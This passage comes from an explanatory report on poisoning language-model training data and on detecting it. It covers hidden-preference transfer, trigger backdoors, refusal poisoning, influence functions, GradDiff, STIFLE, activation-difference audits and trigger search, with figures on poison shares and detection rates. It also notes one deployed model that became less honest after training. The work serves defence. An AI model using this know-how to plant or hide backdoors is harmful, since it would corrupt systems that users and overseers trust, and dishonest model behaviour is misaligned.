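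The same selection can also favour spurious side effects. If a behaviour appeared by chance in one training run, no reader could have predicted it from the data, so the dataset would count as surprising. In a later version of the collection, the researchers retrained models on 540 datasets, and only 66% passed the same test again. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary data could exceed the original threshold for some behaviours, and introduced a stricter threshold.

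This may partly explain why the most surprising datasets transfer less well. Among datasets whose behaviour all three AI auditors identified, 84% affected all five other models, compared with 53% of those that all three missed. An attacker who optimises poison to fool judges may therefore produce a less reliable attack.

Some of the surprise also comes from the scoring, which counted an auditor as wrong if it named a side effect other than the intended one, even if the dataset did have that side effect. In the sample of 540, all three auditors missed 44% of the datasets under the original rule, but 28% when naming any real side effect counted as correct.

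### From laboratory datasets to real training mixes

All three studies used data that differs in important ways from a real training mix. The main Phantom Transfer datasets contained only poisoned examples, and the attack weakens as their share of the data falls. It would therefore probably work for a supplier who provides most of a small fine-tuning dataset, but not for someone who controls a few web pages.

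Homeopathic learning fits real mixes better, because it benefits from the surrounding clean data and needs only a small share of poison, such as about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones (roughly 0.5%). However, the language-model experiments used only two small models, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the clean data usually had to match the poisoned task closely. With the cheating records as the poison, using a common set of general instructions as the clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers only from 6.7% to 9.7%. None of the experiments tested pretraining, and most trained only a small set of added parameters. Training all of Gemma-3-4b-it's parameters instead did produce the German backdoor, but it usually faded as training continued.

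The datasets from the automated search are less realistic, because each has only about 150 records and the models trained on nothing else. Neither study tested what would happen if these datasets were mixed with hundreds of thousands of other records. Their small effects might vanish, or the other records might provide the contrast that ties the behaviour to a trigger, as in the German experiment.

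In at least one real product, Claude Opus 4.7, training on business-skills data made the model less honest. The developer found the problem only after deployment, then used what it had learned to improve the next version's training. The case shows that ordinary-looking records in a full training mix can change a large model's behaviour without the developer noticing before release. Nobody had planted the data, so the case isn't evidence that an attacker could do the same on purpose.

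## Testing what the data does to a model

Keyword screens, measures of domain concentration and searches for attribute clusters all examine what the records contain. The Phantom Transfer datasets contained almost nothing these methods could detect, yet training on the data still changed the models. A defender can measure that change instead. Some methods trace it back to individual records, which the defender can then delete, while others only examine the finished model. All of these measurement methods need a model already trained on the data, so they suit fine-tuning better than pretraining.

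### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a trained model would differ if one record had been missing from its training data. The direct way to find out is to delete the record and train again, but for 10,000 records this would take 10,000 training runs. The influence function replaces those runs with a formula:

θ₋z − θ ≈ (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here θ is the trained model's parameters, θ₋z is the parameters it would have had if trained without record z, and N is the number of records. The gradient ∇L(z) describes how the loss on record z changes as the parameters change. The Hessian H describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. A single record can move the parameters further in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

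In the simplest case, the model has one parameter, the average of ten numbers. With half the squared error as the loss, H is 1 and the gradient is the average minus the number. If the average is 5 and one of the numbers is 14, the gradient for that number is −9, so the formula predicts that removing the 14 would lower the average by 0.9, to 4.1. The actual average after removal is 36/9, or 4.

A defender usually cares about the model's behaviour more than its parameters. Multiplying by the gradient of a test record t gives

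I(z, t) = (1/N) ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

which estimates how much the loss on t would rise if z were missing. A large positive value means that z helped the model a lot with t.

The Hessian is the main obstacle because it has d² entries for a model with d parameters, and inverting it takes a number of steps proportional to d³. Researchers therefore approximate it. Anthropic's approximation made the calculation feasible for models with up to 52 billion parameters.

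### Influence when the meaning is inverted

Influence alone doesn't separate poison from useful data, because both can have a strong effect. *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) examines how influence changes when the meaning of the test text changes. A clean record that links praise with a positive label should help the model classify a favourable review, and its influence should reverse when the review is negated. A poisoned record that links a certain name with a positive label has little to do with the review's meaning, so its influence should stay the same.

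The attack replaced people's names with "James Bond" in 1,000 of 50,000 training records and labelled all 1,000 positive. Li trained T5-small, a very small language model, on this data. The first version of the detector, which used a single way of negating the test text, flagged 653 records, of which 23 were poisoned, a precision of 3.5%. Since 2% of the data was poisoned, this was barely better than picking records at random. Li had also chosen the 100 test texts with the most trigger words, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't do.

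The improved version uses six transformations of three kinds, such as swapping words for their opposites, turning a statement into a negative question, and reordering clauses. Li tested three rules on 1,000 film-review records, of which 3.3% were poisoned.

| Rule | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag records whose influence varies most across transformations | 100% | 66% | 79.5% |
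| Flag records that several kinds of transformation single out | 91% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Combine the two | 100% | 33% | 49.6% |

The second rule caught 30 of the 33 poisoned records with no false alarms, better than almost any text detector so far. The first rule caught all 33 but also flagged 17 clean records. It seems to flag the top 5% whatever the data contains, so its precision couldn't have been above 66% here, and it would presumably remove 50 records from a clean dataset of the same size. The first rule also flags records whose influence varies a lot, although the original idea was that the influence of poison stays the same. Li attributes the variation to each transformation interacting differently with the trigger.

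Li then removed the 50 records that the first rule flagged and retrained the model, and its share of positive answers returned to that of a clean model. (The paper calls this about 3% of the data, but 50 of 1,000 is 5%.) This is a modest result, because the attack had a small effect to begin with. Across 32 test tasks, training on the larger poisoned dataset raised the share of positive answers only from 62.1% to 64.4%, although on one set of tweets it rose from 57.7% to 68.6%.

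The second test used school mathematics problems and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. In 1% of the training problems, Li replaced the names in the same way and changed the answer to a fixed sentence about James Bond. Six of the ten highest-ranked records were poisoned, but only 15 of the top 100 were. Removing those 100 records, a little over 1% of the data, still eliminated the planted answer from the model's output and left accuracy unchanged. The training set has about 7,500 problems, so roughly 60 poisoned ones should have remained. Perhaps the 15 that were removed did most of the harm, but one retraining run isn't enough to show that.

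The full method needed too much memory on a third model, TinyLlama-1.1B. A simple cutoff on influence caught all the poisoned records, but with a precision of 5.9%. Since 5% of the data was poisoned, it flagged about 85% of all records.

Li also set the detection thresholds using two kinds of transformation and tested them on the third, with an average F1 of 86%. This suggests that the method works on new ways of changing the text, but every test used the same James Bond trigger. Screens that need less computation would probably find that trigger too. For example, if half the records in a dataset are positive and a name appears in 1,000 records that are all positive, the name's z-score under the method of He and colleagues is √1,000, or about 32. The influence calculation took up to four hours for 1,000 records on one high-end processor, even with such a small model. At that rate, 50,000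 records would take about 200 hours.

It's also unclear how to invert data that isn't about sentiment. A request to explain an API, unlike a review, has no obvious opposite. Even on the mathematics problems, asking for "the opposite of" each question reversed the influence less cleanly than negating the reviews did.

### Training loss

Measuring the loss on each record takes much less extra compute, because training already calculates it. But filtering out records with high loss failed on Li's data, as it had on Wu and colleagues' benchmark attacks. None of the 1,000 records with the highest loss was poisoned, while a random 1,000 would have included about 20. This is probably because the model again learned the planted rule quickly. The records that keep a high loss are mostly difficult clean ones, and Li found that removing many of them significantly reduced accuracy.

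Some poisoned examples may be easy for a model to predict even before training. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) taught models to refuse harmless questions about a chosen group, such as men, lawyers or supporters of a political party. The poisoned responses were polite refusals, and they also added the same questions about other groups with normal answers. When refusals made up 2% of the data, Llama2-7B refused 68% of questions about the target groups. Even at 12%, the models tested refused only about 2% of questions on other subjects.

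An aligned model has already been trained to refuse, so a standard apology probably has a low loss. Al Mamun and colleagues argue that teaching a refusal therefore takes smaller changes to the parameters than teaching a new behaviour. This leaves little for a loss filter to detect. If loss doesn't distinguish the poisoned records from the clean ones at all, deleting the half of the data with the highest loss is no better than deleting half at random. It removes about half of the poison and leaves the poisoned share about the same.

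Genuine safety data also consists of refusals, so filtering out all refusals would remove examples that teach the model to decline dangerous requests.

### Gradients and the hidden trait

A record's gradient shows, at least in principle, what the record teaches a model, because it gives the direction in which training on that record changes the model. Loss is a single number and doesn't show this direction. Many small changes in the same direction can add up to a visible one. This matters for filtering because, as *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* suggests, some records may show a trait too mildly for a filter to catch.

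*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) presented GradDiff, a method for identifying the trait in Phantom Transfer data without knowing it in advance. The method compares the poisoned datasets with their clean counterparts. A poisoned answer and a clean answer to the same prompt teach a model mostly the same things, such as the subject and the habit of being brief, so comparing them helps to isolate what the hidden preference adds.

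Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of the work, describes a test with 4,000 poisoned answers, each paired with a clean one. GradDiff labelled the four datasets "British spelling", "devotional language", "US politics" and "Soviet history". These labels fit the datasets' subjects (the United Kingdom, Catholicism, Reagan and Stalin) well, though a defender would still have to infer Reagan from "US politics". A similar method based on activations gave vaguer labels.

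This is real progress on data that an oracle judge could barely distinguish from clean text. But a defender who receives a dataset from a supplier doesn't have a clean version of each answer to compare it with. Another model could answer the same prompts, but the comparison would then also pick up ordinary differences between the two models. According to Barlark, the method was slow and expensive to run, the researchers consider Phantom Transfer an unusually easy test for it, and their first results in more realistic settings were negative.

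*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for clean twins by using several datasets written by the same model. Its method, STIFLE, fine-tunes one base model separately on each dataset and compares how the parameters change. If the model that wrote the data has a hidden preference, that preference should change the parameters in much the same way each time. The changes from learning skills should vary more, since datasets of code and conversation teach different skills.

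The method averages the parameter changes and then divides by how much they vary:

û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average change and S is the matrix of variances and covariances across the datasets. In this invented example with three datasets, the changes due to the trait and the skill are uncorrelated, so dividing by each variance is enough.

| Direction | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Average | Variance | Average ÷ variance |
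|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trait | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.02 | 50 |
| Skill | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 0.83 |

The average change points mostly towards the skill, but after the division almost nothing but the trait is left.

Egan and colleagues tested this with preferences for animals in Qwen2.5-7B, on seven tasks unrelated to animals. STIFLE recovered the preferences without labels. Exaggerating the direction made the model mention the animal in unrelated answers, so a person could identify the trait. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no effect on the tasks.

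STIFLE always returns a direction, even if there is no hidden trait, so someone has to amplify it and look at the result. It will also miss a trait that some datasets carry much more strongly than others, or one that the task itself requires. In the tests, the model that wrote the data and the model trained on it had the same base, which makes hidden preferences easier to pass on, so the results don't show whether the method would work on Phantom Transfer between unrelated models. Because STIFLE finds a direction in the parameters, a defender can use it to see what the model learned from the data, but not which records to delete.

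### Traces in a fine-tuned model's activations

A defender with no access to the training data can compare the model before and after fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in their activations over the first five tokens. The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning data, but the difference still revealed the subject of that data. Translating the difference into words gave terms from that subject, and adding it to the model's activations during writing produced text that resembled the training data. For instance, a model trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

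The researchers gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what 33 models had been fine-tuned for. The models included 20 trained on false facts, six with emergent misalignment, and one that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

| What the agent had | Broad purpose identified | Most details identified |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and five test prompts | 91% | 30% |
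| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| Fifty test prompts only | 39% | 1% |

The agent identified the love of cats from the activation differences alone. No reader could have found it in the numbers, so this is one of the clearest cases in which a trait can be detected in a model but not in its data.

The trace depends on narrow training data. When Minder and colleagues mixed 40,000 fine-tuning records with 4,000 unrelated ones, the trace was much weaker, and with 40,000 unrelated ones the agents no longer identified the purpose reliably. The broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. An attacker who controls 1% of a varied dataset would probably be hard to detect this way.

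The method also has the same problem with legitimate data as domain concentration, because a model fine-tuned only on leases should show a clear trace of leases. The agent had to describe what each model had learned, not decide whether it was harmful, and all 33 models had an unusual purpose. A defender therefore can't treat the 91% as a detection rate and compare it with a false-positive rate.

### Searching a model for its trigger

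Backdoors pose a different problem because the behaviour stays hidden until someone enters the trigger. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to test whether a defender can find the backdoor. The defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. Some of the models stop refusing harmful requests when the trigger is present, and others label harmful text as safe or turn hostile in tone. The triggers include single words, phrases, a style of slang and the mention of a particular person.

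The most successful method, which was also the simplest, inserted about 24,000 candidate strings, one at a time, into some 150 prompts and ranked the strings by how often each produced the behaviour. Wherever the backdoor worked well, the planted trigger stood out from the other candidates. Three methods that used gradients to search for the trigger never found it. They found strings that made the model misbehave but did not resemble the trigger, much like the strings researchers use to break the safety training of ordinary models.

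The look-up was easier than a real search would be, though. Hughes and colleagues put the real trigger on the candidate list and inserted every candidate in the position that the attacker had used. Most of the models had also trained on data that was 10% poison, much more than many attacks need. The test therefore shows that a defender could recognise the trigger among thousands of other strings, but not that a defender could come up with it. Even recognising it takes about 3.6 million model responses, and trying every pair of words from the same list would mean 576 million candidates.

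No method found every backdoor. But many of the poisoned models were unusually easy to break with strings other than the trigger, and some had unusual scores on a truthfulness test. A defender could treat these as warning signs without knowing the trigger.

A scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 looks for candidate triggers. Language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models tend to reproduce parts of the poisoned data, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner gets the model to repeat memorised text, then ranks fragments of it by whether they produce the unusual attention patterns and predictable outputs typical of a trigger. It needs the model's weights but not the training data or a guess at the planted behaviour. It works best when the trigger always leads to the same output, so it mostly can't detect a general shift in opinion.

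### Questioning the model

The easiest check after training is to ask the model questions. Draganov and colleagues asked models trained on Phantom Transfer data questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" and used GPT-5 as the judge. GPT-5 flagged as suspicious 100% of the evaluations of models with a plain preference for Reagan, but also 30% of those of a clean model. A single suspicious verdict is therefore weak evidence, and the defender needs a clean model for comparison.

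Direct questioning did much worse on the backdoored models because they favour Catholicism mainly when Reagan comes up, so questions that don't mention him are unlikely to reveal the preference. The plain attack was easy to detect with questions about favourites, which are close to how the researchers measured its success, but an auditor who asked only about cooking might have missed it.

The researchers also had the models complete openings such as "My loyalty is to". This test gave mixed results on the plain attack and worse results on the backdoor. Petri, an automated tool that uses one language model to question another, gave poisoned and clean models similar scores in both cases.

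### Cost, access and reach

| Method | What the defender needs | Main cost | Poison found in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | The data and a reference dataset | Counting words | Invented trigger words |
| Influence with inverted meaning | The data, a model trained on it, and text with a clear opposite | About four hours per 1,000 records for a very small model | A name used as a trigger |
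| GradDiff | The data and clean counterparts | Slow gradient calculations | Phantom Transfer preferences |
| STIFLE | Several datasets from one model | One fine-tuning run per dataset | Preferences hidden in unrelated data |
| Activation differences | The model before and after fine-tuning | Running both on 10,000 short texts | Narrow fine-tuning, including number lists |
| Trigger look-up | The finished model, the feared behaviour and a list of candidates | Millions of responses | Triggers on the list |
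| Direct questions | The finished model and a clean one | A set of questions and a judge | A general preference |

The false-positive rates are hard to compare. Li's two main rules flagged 0% and 1.8% of the clean film reviews, lower than the rates for the basic word filter and the basic LLM judge on clean data. But Li's rates come from only 967 clean records and one attack. The 30% for direct questioning is a share of evaluations rather than records. A false alarm from a word filter removes one record, but one from direct questioning casts doubt on a whole model, and a developer who acted on it would have to discard the training run or at least investigate it.

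The methods that detect the best-hidden poison are also the least able to locate it. GradDiff and STIFLE can identify a preference that no one can see in the text, but the signal is spread over so many records that deleting a few may not help. The practical response is often to reject the whole dataset or replace the model that generated it. A trigger word is easier to remove once the defender knows it, because a simple search will find every record that contains it.

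Mixing clean data into the test model's training can bring out a backdoor like the German one, but can also hide the trace in the activations. A careful defender would therefore have to test the suspect batch both alone and in the full mixture.
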